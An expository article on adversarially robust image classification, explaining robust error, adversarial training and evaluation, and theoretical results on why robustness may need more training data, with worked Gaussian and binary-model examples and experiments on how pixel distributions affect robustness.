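# Sample complexity of adversarially robust classification and the limits of better training algorithms

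## Robust error, the generalisation gap and sample complexity

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "dog" or "lorry", to a picture based on its pixel values. Developers usually build one by adjusting a neural network's parameters until its outputs match the labels on many training pictures. A good classifier also labels most new pictures correctly. Since about 2013, researchers have known that someone with access to such a network can usually make it mislabel a picture it had labelled correctly, by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. Adversarially robust classification aims to keep the label correct under such changes, and it has proved much harder than ordinary classification. One proposed reason is that there is too little training data. Robustness may need many more examples than ordinary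 accuracy does, in which case a better training algorithm would help only up to a point.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy moved every pixel value in a picture of a panda up or down by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit in an 8-bit image. GoogLeNet, a network trained on the large ImageNet photograph collection, then classified the picture as a gibbon. This became the field's standard illustration, and reviews such as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) still reprint it.

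Random changes of that size would mostly cancel each other out. Goodfellow and colleagues instead used the gradient of the network's loss (the number that training tries to make small) to choose the direction for each pixel, so that every change pushed the loss up. The simplest example is a linear classifier, which adds up d pixel values, each multiplied by a weight. If the weights have average size m, moving every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the total by ε·m·d, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel moves by more than ε. A linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error got 99% of them wrong after such an attack, with ε at a quarter of the full brightness range.

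### Standard error, robust error and the perturbation set

Let x be an input, y its correct label and f a classifier, with the pair (x, y) drawn at random from some data distribution. The standard error of f is the share of new, unaltered examples that it gets wrong:

standard error = P[ f(x) ≠ y ]

The perturbation set B(x) contains all the altered versions of x that the adversary may choose. In most of the literature, and wherever nothing else is stated, it holds every input whose coordinates each differ from those of x by at most ε:

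B(x) = { x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every coordinate i }

Robust error is the share of new examples for which the adversary has at least one winning choice:

robust error = P[ f(x′) ≠ y for some x′ in B(x) ]

Robust accuracy is one minus this. Because x itself belongs to B(x), robust error can never be lower than standard error.

The field's main test bed is CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The usual ε for it is 8/255, so each colour value may change by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. Researchers choose ε small enough that the true label stays the same throughout the perturbation set. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, describe resistance to such small changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. A real-world adversary could also rotate a picture or shift its colours.

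Training can use only the n examples at hand. The robust training error is the share of those examples for which the classifier mislabels some member of the perturbation set. Robust empirical risk minimisation picks, from a fixed class of classifiers, one with the lowest robust training error. Most theorems about robust training concern this rule, which Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) study in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*.

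### Adversarial training

What engineers actually run is an approximation to that rule. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a minimum over the network's parameters θ of an expected maximum over perturbations:

min over θ of E[ max over x′ in B(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

L is the loss, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. To approximate the inner maximum, the attack starts at a random point of B(x) and moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss. It repeats this step a fixed number of times (seven in the CIFAR-10 runs of Mądry and colleagues), projecting the result back to the nearest point of B(x) whenever a step leaves it. The training algorithm then adjusts θ to lower the loss at the final altered image and goes on to the next batch.

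The strength of the inner attack matters a good deal. When Goodfellow and colleagues added random noise of size ε to handwritten digits during training, their network still misclassified 86% of adversarial examples, compared with 89% without noise. Training a larger network on single-step gradient attacks reduced the error under that same attack to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues later found that, for large ε, networks trained this way had no resistance to the multi-step version.

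### Measuring robust accuracy

Computing robust accuracy exactly is infeasible for large networks. Croce and colleagues note that it is NP-hard even for a network with one layer. Researchers therefore attack the network and count the test images on which every attack fails, which gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. This bound can be loose. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues correctly labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images, 56.1% after a single-step attack, 50.0% after seven steps of projected gradient descent and 45.8% after twenty.

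Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many inflated robustness results to the fixed step size and usual loss function of the ordinary projected gradient attack. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero and no longer guides the attack. For one published defence, dividing the network's output scores by a constant made the attack work again without changing any of the network's predicted labels.

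Croce and Hein's AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. The first two are projected gradient attacks that set their own step size, and one of them uses a loss that does not change when the network's outputs are rescaled. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs, so hiding the gradients does not protect against it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. They proposed it as a minimum test for new defences and did not regard it as the strongest possible attack.

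RobustBench is the public leaderboard that grew out of this work. It uses AutoAttack as its standard test and excludes classifiers that would score well on the test without being more robust, such as those with zero gradients or random outputs. It also accepts results from attacks tailored to a particular defence, and shows the lowest robust accuracy found for each classifier.

### The 2018 observation and three meanings of "gap"

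*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) drew attention to the role of data by reporting adversarial training runs on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. On MNIST the network reached about 90% robust accuracy, and its robust error was similar on training and test images. On CIFAR-10 the network fitted the training set completely, even under attack, but on test images its robust accuracy was only 47%, while its standard accuracy was about 87%. The network was therefore large enough, and the training procedure good enough, to achieve robustness on the training images, but much of that robustness did not carry over to new ones.

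Those numbers are now out of date. The most robust CIFAR-10 model listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) has a robust accuracy of 75.28%. Researchers have since found that robust test error can start to rise while robust training error is still falling, which they call robust overfitting. But the 2018 result shaped the later debate, and it is a convenient example for separating three quantities that are all called "the gap".

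The robust generalisation gap is robust error on new examples minus robust error on the training examples. For the 2018 network it was about 50 points. The accuracy gap is standard accuracy minus robust accuracy, both on new examples, and for the same network it was 87 − 47 = 40 points. The 98 CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's comparison still show a wide gap, averaging 87.5% standard and 53.4% robust accuracy. Bunzel uses "accuracy gap" differently, to mean the standard accuracy that a robust model loses relative to an ordinary one. That loss averages 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 when the two models have matching or closely related architectures. The sample-complexity gap is how many more examples robust classification needs than standard classification, and it can't be measured from a single training run.

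A small generalisation gap or accuracy gap does not mean that a classifier performs well. A classifier that labels every picture "cat" has no gap of either kind, yet on ten equally common classes it is wrong nine times out of ten. Similarly, Mądry and colleagues found that their smallest networks, when trained against a strong attack, learned to give the same answer for every input.

The claim that robustness needs more data regardless of the algorithm is about the sample-complexity gap, as are the replies that the data distribution or the learning rule determines the size of that gap. Claims that some limits remain even with unlimited data are about the accuracy gap, since more examples cannot remove an error that every classifier must make. Arguments about computation or model size also concern the accuracy gap, and sometimes robust training error, which stays high when a network is too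 small to fit the altered images. Experiments with additional photographs, generated images or new training algorithms measure robust test accuracy and the robust generalisation gap, so conclusions about sample complexity need a further argument.

### How many examples a learner needs

The 2018 curves show that one training procedure failed to learn a robust classifier from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. They do not prove that 50,000 images are too few, because another procedure might have done better with the same images. Ruling that out requires an information-theoretic lower bound, which is a number of examples below which no learning procedure succeeds, however much computation it uses.

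The standard sample complexity for a target error α is the smallest n for which some learning procedure, given n random examples, produces with high probability a classifier whose standard error is at most α. The robust sample complexity is defined the same way, with robust error in place of standard error. The theory for standard error is old and nearly complete. Its central quantity is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how flexible a class of classifiers is. The VC dimension v is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way, or "shatter".

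If each classifier labels as positive every point on a line to the right of some threshold, a single point can receive either label. With two points, no threshold makes the left one positive and the right one negative, so v = 1. If each classifier is instead a half-plane, positive on one side of a straight line, the three corners of a triangle can receive all eight combinations of labels, but no set of four points can receive all sixteen. If one of the four lies within the triangle formed by the others, no line separates it from all three. Otherwise the four form a quadrilateral, and no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. So v = 3, and for half-spaces in d dimensions v = d + 1.

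A construction in *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) shows why v sets a lower bound on the number of examples needed. It takes v points that the class can shatter, gives one of them probability 1 − 4α, and spreads the remaining 4α evenly over the others. Coin flips determine the labels of these rare points. For every outcome of the flips, some classifier in the class fits the labels exactly.

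The sample contains no information about the labels of rare points missing from it, so any learner, however much computing power it has, gets half of those labels wrong on average. If the sample includes fewer than half of the rare points, the missing ones have a total probability above 2α, and the expected error is above α. The learner therefore needs to see about (v − 1)/2 rare points. Since only a fraction 4α of its examples are rare, it needs at least roughly (v − 1)/(8α) examples, or 1,250 when v = 101 and α = 1%.

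The matching upper bound is close. If some member of the class labels everything correctly, then any rule that picks a member consistent with the sample succeeds with a number of examples of order

(1/α) · ( v·log(1/α) + log(1/δ) )

where δ is the permitted probability of failure. According to *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), this exceeds the lower bound only by the factor log(1/α), and a learner that Hanneke published in 2016 removes even that. Hanneke's learner is improper, meaning that it may output something outside the given class, such as a majority vote of several members. A proper learner must output a member of the class, and *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) notes that proper learners cannot in general avoid the extra factor. For standard error, then, the choice of learning rule changes the worst-case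 count by a logarithm at most. Whether the same is true of robust error is one of the main points in dispute.

These bounds are distribution-free, meaning that they give a number of examples that suffices for a given class of classifiers whatever distribution the data come from. Distribution-specific results apply to one family of distributions. The most studied is the Gaussian model, in which the two classes are spherical Gaussians centred at an unknown mean vector and its negative. Something in the family has to be unknown, because no examples would be needed if the exact distribution were given.

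Neither kind of result necessarily applies to photographs. A distribution-free lower bound may rest on a distribution that would never occur in practice, like the one above with coin-flip labels. A distribution-specific bound can be exact for data that look nothing like images. Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023), in *It Is All About Data*, reviewed 77 papers on how data affect robustness and found that most of the formal derivations use simple synthetic distributions with unrealistic assumptions, while most of the experiments use only image datasets.

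### Four explanations

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four mutually exclusive possible reasons why all known classifiers were vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one is computationally intractable, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. On a real dataset, each could account for part of the error, but the main explanations in the literature still fall into similar categories.

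Schmidt and colleagues hold that for some data distributions robust classification needs far more examples than standard classification, whatever the algorithm. Montasser and colleagues emphasise the learning rule, because some classes that no proper learner can learn robustly become robustly learnable when the learner may output a classifier outside the class. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) argues that some robust error would remain even with unlimited data, at a level that depends on the data distribution, the strength of the adversary and how perturbations are measured. The remaining explanation is that computation or model size limits robustness. The data may suffice to identify a robust classifier while no feasible algorithm finds it or no network of practical size represents it. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (2018) adds the case in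 which no efficient program can compute the robust classifier's answers.

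## The case that robustness needs more data whatever the algorithm

Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for one simple family of distributions, a learner can reach 99% standard accuracy from a single example but needs many more examples to become robust, and that this number grows with the input dimension. The proof holds however much computing power the learner has and whatever kind of classifier it outputs. If photographs are like this family, CIFAR-10's 50,000 images may be too few to train an ordinary convolutional network to be robust, and a new training method that uses the same images would not change that.

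### The Gaussian model

In the Gaussian model, two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1, form spherical clouds around θ and −θ, where θ is the unknown mean vector with d coordinates. An input from class y is

x = y·θ + σ·g

where g is a vector of d independent standard Gaussian values and σ sets the noise level. The length of θ is √d, so a typical coordinate has size 1, and σ is a constant times d^(1/4).

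With a million coordinates, d^(1/4) is about 32, so the noise in any one coordinate can be many times larger than the signal. But a classifier can still separate the classes well by adding up all the coordinates, because the total signal grows in proportion to d and the total noise only in proportion to √d.

The adversary may change each coordinate of an input by up to ε, where ε is at most 1/4. This is too little to cancel a typical coordinate of θ, and a classifier that used the true θ would be almost perfectly robust. Any difficulty in this model therefore comes from learning θ from examples.

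One example (x₁, y₁) is enough to achieve low standard error. The learner sets w = y₁·x₁ and labels each new input by the sign of the inner product w·x. Schmidt and colleagues show that this classifier has a standard error of at most 1% with high probability if σ is below a small constant times d^(1/4).

For robust error they analyse the natural extension, which averages the examples after multiplying each by its label:

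w = (1/n)·Σ yᵢ·xᵢ

The robust error of this averaged-vector classifier is at most 1% once n reaches a constant times ε²√d. (If ε is below about d^(−1/4)/4, one example is still enough.)

The lower bound applies to every learner. Suppose θ is drawn at random with independent standard Gaussian coordinates, and the number of examples n is below a constant times ε²√d / log d. Then any learner's expected robust error is at least ½·(1 − 1/d), which is close to one half when d is large. A classifier that always answers +1 has a robust error of one half, so with this few examples no learner can do much better on average than that classifier.

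For a fixed ε, robust classification needs between order √d / log d and order √d samples, while standard classification needs one.

Distribution-free theory could not have revealed this gap. Linear classifiers on a million inputs have a VC dimension of about a million, so the coin-flip construction requires some 12.5 million examples for a standard error of 1%. The Gaussian clouds are so much easier than that worst case that one example is enough. Schmidt and colleagues make a similar point about the older bounds based on margins, the distances between the data and the decision boundary. Those bounds already predict that the number of examples needed for low standard error grows with d, which hides the gap.

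Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, restated the result for problems in which standard classification is harder. Let n₀ be the number of examples that brings standard error down to one third. The averaged-vector classifier then reaches a robust error of 0.1% with

n₀ · 4ε²·√(d/n₀)

examples, and every learner stays near one half below n₀ · ε²·√(d/n₀) / (8 log d). The price of robustness, as a multiple of n₀, is thus about ε²·√(d/n₀). It falls as the standard problem gets harder, and there is a gap only when d is much larger than n₀/ε⁴. Schmidt was also an author of this 2019 paper, which calls the model the only known formal example of an information-theoretic gap between standard and robust classification.

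### A worked example

Take d = 10⁶, a mean vector of all ones, σ = 15.8 (half of d^(1/4)) and ε = 0.25. Against a linear classifier with weights w, the adversary's best move is the sign attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, which lowers the score of the correct class by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. This gives an exact formula, which Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, use in a more general form:

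robust error = P[ Z > (w·θ − ε·Σ|wᵢ|) / (σ·‖w‖₂) ]

Here Z is a standard Gaussian value and ‖w‖₂ is the length of w. Setting ε = 0 gives the standard error.

With one training example, each weight is 1 plus noise of standard deviation 15.8. For a new input from class +1, the score has a mean w·θ of about 1,000,000 and a standard deviation σ·‖w‖₂ of about 250,000. The mean is 4 standard deviations above zero, so the classifier mislabels about 0.003% of unperturbed inputs.

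The weights have an average absolute size of 12.6, almost all of it noise, so their absolute values sum to 12.6 million. The adversary can move the score by a quarter of that sum, or 3.16 million. This lowers the average score to −2.16 million, which is 8.6 standard deviations on the wrong side of zero. The robust error is therefore practically 100%, which is worse than always giving the same answer.

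Averaging 15 examples shrinks the noise in each weight from 15.8 to 4.1, and the average absolute weight falls to 3.35. The attack can now move the score by 838,000, which leaves a margin of 162,000 from the original million. The standard deviation of the score falls to about 66,000, so the margin is 2.44 standard deviations and the robust error is 0.7%. With 14 examples, the robust error would still be 2.5%.

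Lecture notes by Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues (2023), *Kernels, Data & Physics*, trace the extra data requirement to noise in the learned weights. These weights are θ plus noise, and the attack can push against both parts. The noise largely cancels out on an ordinary test input, but the adversary can match its perturbation to the sign of each error. The push against the noise contributes roughly 0.8·ε·d·σ/√n, compared with a signal of d. For the signal to be larger, n has to exceed the order of ε²σ², which is the order of ε²√d when σ is proportional to d^(1/4).

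Repeating the calculation with d = 10⁸ and σ = 50, again half of d^(1/4), shows the growth. One example still gives a standard error of 0.003%. Robust error develops as follows:

| Examples | d = 10⁶, σ = 15.8 | d = 10⁸, σ = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 100% | about 100% |
| 5 | 99.99% | about 100% |
| 10 | 58% | about 100% |
| 15 | 0.7% | about 100% |
| 100 | about 0% | 75% |
| 117 | about 0% | 0.8% |

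When d increases a hundredfold, the number of examples needed for 1% robust error grows from 15 to 117. The number at which robust error crosses one half grows about tenfold, from between 10 and 11 to between 103 and 104, consistent with √d scaling. The 1% figure grows a little less because the problem with smaller d needs relatively more examples to reduce the error from one half to 1%.

### Why no learner escapes

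The argument so far shows only that averaging needs many examples. The lower bound must hold for every possible learner, so Schmidt and colleagues analyze what any learner can infer about θ from the examples.

The learner turns n examples into a classifier f. Since f depends on θ only through those examples, one can hold the examples and f fixed and ask which mean vectors remain plausible. Before any data arrive, each coordinate of θ has a standard Gaussian distribution. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the distribution of θ given the examples. It is again Gaussian, and its mean is

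μ = n/(σ² + n) · (average of yᵢ·xᵢ)

with variance σ²/(σ² + n) in each coordinate. When n is much smaller than σ², this variance is barely below its starting value of 1, and the factor in front pulls μ strongly towards zero. With σ = 15.8 and one example, a typical coordinate of μ is 0.06, while the true coordinates have a typical size of 1. The learner knows almost nothing about any single coordinate, even though its many faint clues together are enough for standard classification.

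A new input from class +1 is θ plus fresh noise. Given only the examples, both parts are uncertain, and their sum has a Gaussian distribution centred on μ, called the posterior predictive distribution. The distribution for class −1 has the same shape and is centred on −μ.

If every coordinate of μ is at most ε in absolute value, the adversary can subtract μ from every input of class +1 and add μ to every input of class −1. Both classes then have the same distribution, centered at the origin.

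Let p be the share of the central cloud that the classifier f labels −1. After the shift, f misclassifies a share p of class +1 and a share 1 − p of class −1. The two classes are equally common, so the average error is one half for any p. This holds however the learner found f and whatever the shape of its decision regions, so a neural network of any size has the same error as a linear rule.

It remains to check how often every coordinate of μ is small enough. Across random draws of θ and the examples, each coordinate of μ is Gaussian with variance n/(σ² + n), and the largest of d such values is about √(2 log d) standard deviations from zero. The shift is therefore almost always allowed when n is below the order of ε²σ²/log d. The explicit condition that Schmidt and colleagues prove is

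n ≤ ε²σ² / (8 log d)

and σ² of order √d turns this into the theorem.

The argument also produces perturbations that transfer. In experiments, a perturbation computed against one neural network often fools another, even one with a different architecture. In the Gaussian model, the shift μ depends only on the training examples, so the adversary doesn't need access to the classifier. The same vector, with its sign set by the class, gives every classifier that any learner could have built from those examples an expected error of one half. The model shows that similar training data can be enough to make perturbations transfer, though real networks may share adversarial examples for other reasons.

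The shift is the same for all inputs of a class, so it amounts to moving the class mean. Schmidt and colleagues point out that their bound therefore also applies when no adversary perturbs individual inputs and the test distribution has shifted from the training distribution by up to ε in each coordinate.

### How sharp the bound is

The explicit condition is too weak to be useful for the worked example. It covers n ≤ 1.06 at d = 10⁸ and only n ≤ 0.14 at d = 10⁶, so at d = 10⁶ it does not cover a learner with even one example. The upper bound is also loose. At d = 10⁶ and ε = 0.25, its explicit form assumes σ ≤ d^(1/4)/32 = 0.99 and requires 64ε²√d = 4,000 examples, while the exact formula shows that one example is enough with so little noise.

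Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, found that the lower bound is weak because it counts only the cases in which the adversary can make the two clouds coincide, even though clouds that overlap heavily without coinciding also cause errors. They derived the smallest expected robust error that any learner can achieve when θ comes from the Gaussian prior. The adversary moves each coordinate of μ towards zero by ε, or to zero if the coordinate is smaller than ε in magnitude. The remaining distance between the clouds, relative to the noise, determines the error.

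Evaluating this result with d = 10⁶, σ = 15.8 and ε = 0.25 gives a minimum robust error of 49.6% with one example, about 10% with five, 1.4% with seven and 0.4% with eight. Under this prior, no learner, whether or not it uses averaging, can reach 1% robust error with fewer than eight examples, although one is plenty for standard accuracy. With d = 10⁸ and σ = 50, the best possible learner needs about 37 examples. This increase is smaller than the tenfold increase in √d, which is consistent with the logarithm in the lower bound. The number of examples this learner needs grows a little more slowly than √d, which is the growth rate for the averaged-vector classifier.

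The best learner differs from the averaged-vector classifier only in that it shrinks each estimated coordinate by ε and drops those smaller than ε, because the adversary can erase them. Without this correction, the averaged-vector classifier converges with unlimited data to the best standard classifier, which is generally not the best robust one, as Dan and colleagues note. In their simulation with 50 dimensions and ε = 0.1, its robust error levelled off above the optimum, while the error of a classifier with the correction kept approaching it. The correction makes no difference in the worked example, because all coordinates of θ are equal and shrinking them by the same amount leaves the direction unchanged.

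Dan and colleagues also object to the assumptions of the 2018 theorem. Low noise, widely separated classes and a Gaussian prior on θ made it hard, in their view, to compare the result with classification without an adversary. They dropped the prior and asked how a learner does on the worst mean vector and noise pattern of a given difficulty. Let r be the separation between the classes, in standard deviations, that remains after the adversary's best shift. The learner's robust error then exceeds the lowest possible value by an amount of the order

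e^(−r²/8) · d/n

up to lower-order terms in r. Standard classification obeys the same law, with r measured before the shift. So the price of robustness here is the separation that the adversary removes, which can be negligible or enormous depending on θ and ε. Their analysis relies on a sample large enough to estimate the mean accurately, with n well above d, whereas the √d gap appears when n is far below d. It is therefore no refutation of the earlier result, but it does show how much that result depends on the chosen regime.

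### What "no algorithm" means

The lower bound is an average over mean vectors, so it implies that every learner does badly on some θ, and on most θ drawn from the Gaussian prior. It doesn't imply that any single θ is hard for all learners, because a learner that always outputs the classifier sign(θ₀·x) for some fixed guess θ₀ needs no examples and is almost perfectly robust if the guess is right.

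Partial knowledge also helps. If the learner in the worked example knows that all coordinates of θ are equal, it only has to find out whether they are +1 or −1. The sum of the coordinates of a single labelled example distinguishes the two cases by 63 standard deviations, and the resulting classifier withstands the attack with a margin of 47 standard deviations.

Weaker knowledge is also enough. A learner that knows only that the coordinates come in blocks of 100 with equal values can average its one example within each block. This cuts the noise in each weight from 15.8 to 1.58. The margin after the attack is then 21 standard deviations, so the learner needs one example instead of 15.

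That example is plausible for images, where neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. Convolutional networks have assumptions of this kind built in, whereas the theorem's learner has no such prior knowledge. A better training algorithm can therefore beat the bound, but only if it adds correct information about the data that the examples do not supply. More computation or a better optimiser is not enough on its own.

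Schmidt and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They conclude that, for images, strong robustness requires a number of examples that grows polynomially with the dimension if the algorithm works for all or most values of θ. An algorithm might instead work for the values that correspond to real datasets and fail on most others. They reply that such an algorithm must contain prior information, explicitly or implicitly, and that the usual advice in deep learning is to build in little of it. They see the theorem as a reason to reconsider that advice, because more prior information could produce more robust classifiers.

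They also concede that σ may be much smaller for real images. That would greatly reduce the number of examples needed, which scales with σ² in the model. In the worked example, reducing σ from 15.8 to 4 would make the classifier robust after a single example. Photographs do not come from two spherical clouds, so the right value cannot be looked up, and the theorem provides no way to estimate an equivalent noise level from a dataset.

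A further difficulty, which they do not address, is that the Gaussian model, taken literally, predicts no sample-complexity gap on CIFAR-10, the dataset it was meant to explain. Fifteen examples, or even 117, are far fewer than the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. Each image has 3,072 colour values, and with d = 3,072, σ again at half of d^(1/4) and ε = 0.25, the averaged-vector classifier needs only two or three examples to reach a robust error of 1%. The version by Carmon and colleagues is even less favourable. At ε = 0.25 there is a gap only if d is much larger than 256·n₀, so for d = 3,072 the standard problem would have to be solvable with far fewer than 12 examples, whereas classifying CIFAR-10 photographs takes thousands.

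If anything carries over from the Gaussian model to real data, it is the way the data requirement grows and the mechanism behind that growth. Small estimation errors spread over many coordinates are harmless on average, but an adversary can perturb the input so that their effects add up. Schmidt and colleagues regard the model's simplicity as a strength because, if classifiers with just enough data for high standard accuracy are bound to be vulnerable even on two Gaussians, it should be no surprise that neural networks are vulnerable on photographs. They add that any more complicated distribution that can simulate the Gaussian model inherits its hardness.

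This is a sound argument that a shortage of data can by itself cause adversarial vulnerability. It is much weaker evidence that such a shortage is the main cause for any particular image dataset, since nobody has shown that CIFAR-10 behaves like the Gaussian model at a relevant scale. Schmidt and colleagues based their claims about images on experiments that trained networks on subsets of real datasets.

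Even within the model, the additional data that the theorem requires may be easier to collect than labeled data, because Carmon and colleagues and *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) proved that the additional examples need no labels.

The 2018 paper leaves open whether the gap can exceed √d for some distributions that still have a robust classifier. It also leaves open whether classifiers with high standard accuracy and little training data must have robust errors close to 100%, as the averaged vector does after one example. It does show that the gap is not universal. In a second model, with binary features instead of Gaussian ones, standard classification is just as easy, and a slightly non-linear classifier becomes robust without extra examples.

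## The case that the data distribution sets the price of robustness

The contrast between the Gaussian and binary models shows that two problems can be equally easy for ordinary classification but differ greatly in difficulty for robust classification. Some other property of the data must explain the difference.

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure that property. Xiong and colleagues found many candidates in the literature, including the number of input features, the type of distribution, how densely the examples of a class lie together, the distance between classes and the share of wrong labels. Most of the papers they reviewed test one candidate at a time, although it is hard to vary one without changing others. For instance, removing features lowers the dimension but can also bring the classes closer together.

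### Binary features and thresholding

In the binary model, which Schmidt and colleagues call the Bernoulli model, every coordinate of an input is +1 or −1. The classes again lie around an unknown vector θ and its negative, but θ now consists of +1s and −1s, and the noise consists of flipped signs:

xᵢ = y·θᵢ with probability ½ + τ, and −y·θᵢ otherwise

The data are noisier when the bias τ is smaller. If τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4), the one-example classifier from the Gaussian model, sign(w·x) with w = y₁·x₁, again has a standard classification error of at most 1%.

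If d = 10⁶ and τ = 0.0316, each coordinate agrees with its class only 53% of the time. The score of a new input averages 4,000 on the correct side with a standard deviation of about 1,000, so the classifier mislabels 0.003% of inputs, as in the Gaussian example. But every weight is +1 or −1, so an adversary who moves each coordinate by 0.0158 shifts the score by 15,800, which puts the average score almost 12 standard deviations on the wrong side. Averaging more examples helps, as before, and with 16 of them the robust error falls below 1%.

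Schmidt and colleagues prove that the expected robust error of every linear classifier stays near one half until n reaches the order of ε²d/log d, which is about √d/log d when ε is comparable to τ. For larger ε, no amount of data helps a linear classifier. In the example, an ε of 0.063 cancels the entire average signal even if the weights equal the true θ.

Thresholding, a small non-linear step, removes the problem. It replaces each coordinate with +1 if it is zero or more and with −1 if it is negative. A change of less than 1 cannot alter the sign of a coordinate that started at +1 or −1, so thresholding recovers the original input exactly. If the one-example classifier is applied after thresholding, its robust error equals its standard error for every ε below 1.

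This works because the data leave a wide gap around the threshold, which Gaussian data do not. In the Gaussian example with d = 10⁶, σ = 15.8 and ε = 0.25, the adversary can lower the correct class's score by flipping about 6,300 coordinates that lie close enough to zero. These are only about 0.6% of all coordinates, but flipping them takes the average score of a thresholded one-example classifier from about 2,500 to about −10,000.

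MNIST digits are nearly black and white, so the Bernoulli model predicts that thresholding should help. Schmidt and colleagues tested this by replacing a network's first layer with two fixed filters. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, one filter outputs zero for values up to ε and the other for values up to 1 − ε, so a black pixel gives zero in both even after the adversary changes it by up to ε. They trained networks with and without the filters on MNIST subsets of different sizes, and those with the filters needed significantly fewer examples to become robust. At ε = 0.1, adding the filters with no other change to the architecture or training algorithm gave nearly the best robustness then known.

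The original network could have learned such filters from the data, and hard-coding them only reduced what it could represent. The gain therefore came from correct prior knowledge about the data, which the Gaussian lower bound does not rule out. On CIFAR-10 the same filters made no significant difference. Its colour values take every level between dark and light, so an adversary can push many of them across any threshold.

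### Changing the pixels but not the picture

MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ in much more than their pixel values, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of near-binary pixels. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, changed each dataset's pixel values while keeping the images recognisable. They blurred MNIST digits to make them less binary and "saturated" CIFAR-10 photographs, pushing each colour value away from mid-grey towards 0 or 1. They trained and tested on each changed version with the same network and ε.

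Blurring hardly affected ordinary training, whose accuracy on MNIST stayed between 98.5% and 99.3%. Robust accuracy at ε = 0.3, however, fell from 98.1% on fully black-and-white digits to 95.1% on the originals and 83.1% on the most blurred ones. The effect on CIFAR-10, at ε = 8/255, was larger:

| Saturation level | Standard accuracy, ordinary training | Standard accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
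|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (closer to grey) | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| 2 (original) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| Fully binary | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

At level 16, ordinary training loses two points of accuracy and adversarial training gains 36 points of robust accuracy. The number of images, the network and the algorithm are the same throughout.

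These figures come from ordinary projected gradient attacks, since AutoAttack did not yet exist, and some may be too high. But weak attacks cannot explain the whole pattern, because it also appeared when Ding and colleagues used a training method that gives a mathematical guarantee against every attack within ε. This method guaranteed a robust error of at most 3% on black-and-white MNIST and at most 37.7% on the original digits.

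Saturation may help because it moves colour values too far from mid-grey for the adversary to push them across it. The adversary can change a colour value by up to 0.031. In an original photograph, a value can be as close as 0.002 to mid-grey. The minimum distance rises to 0.031 at level 4, which is just within the adversary's reach, then to 0.125 at level 8 and 0.25 at level 16. From level 8 on, the adversary cannot change whether a value is darker or lighter than mid-grey, and the margin is wide enough that a network need not learn the threshold exactly. A network that used only this information would in effect be classifying binary images, and ordinary training on binary images reaches 80.3% accuracy. The robust accuracies at high saturation are just below that figure.

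The training accuracies fit this reading. On the original photographs, robust accuracy was 90.3% on the training set and 43.2% on the test set, a robust generalisation gap of 47 points. At saturation level 16, the gap was about 20 points, the same as the ordinary generalisation gap on fully binary images. Saturation seems to have removed the part of the gap due to the adversary and left the part due to the difficulty of recognising objects in such images.

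However, saturating incoming photographs does not defend a classifier. The adversary in this experiment had to act after the saturation, but a real adversary can push pixel values across mid-grey before the saturation spreads them apart. This is consistent with the failure of thresholding on CIFAR-10.

A dataset that is harder for ordinary classification can be easier for robust classification. Ding and colleagues took Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes, and made a second version that showed only the outlines. Standard accuracy under ordinary training dropped from 92.7% to 88.3%, but robust accuracy under adversarial training rose from 65.3% to 86.6%. Even brightening or darkening CIFAR-10 photographs, as a different camera setting might, changed robust accuracy considerably, though it barely affected standard accuracy under ordinary training. A defence's score on one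 benchmark is therefore a poor guide to its score on a slightly different one.

### The signal left after the attack

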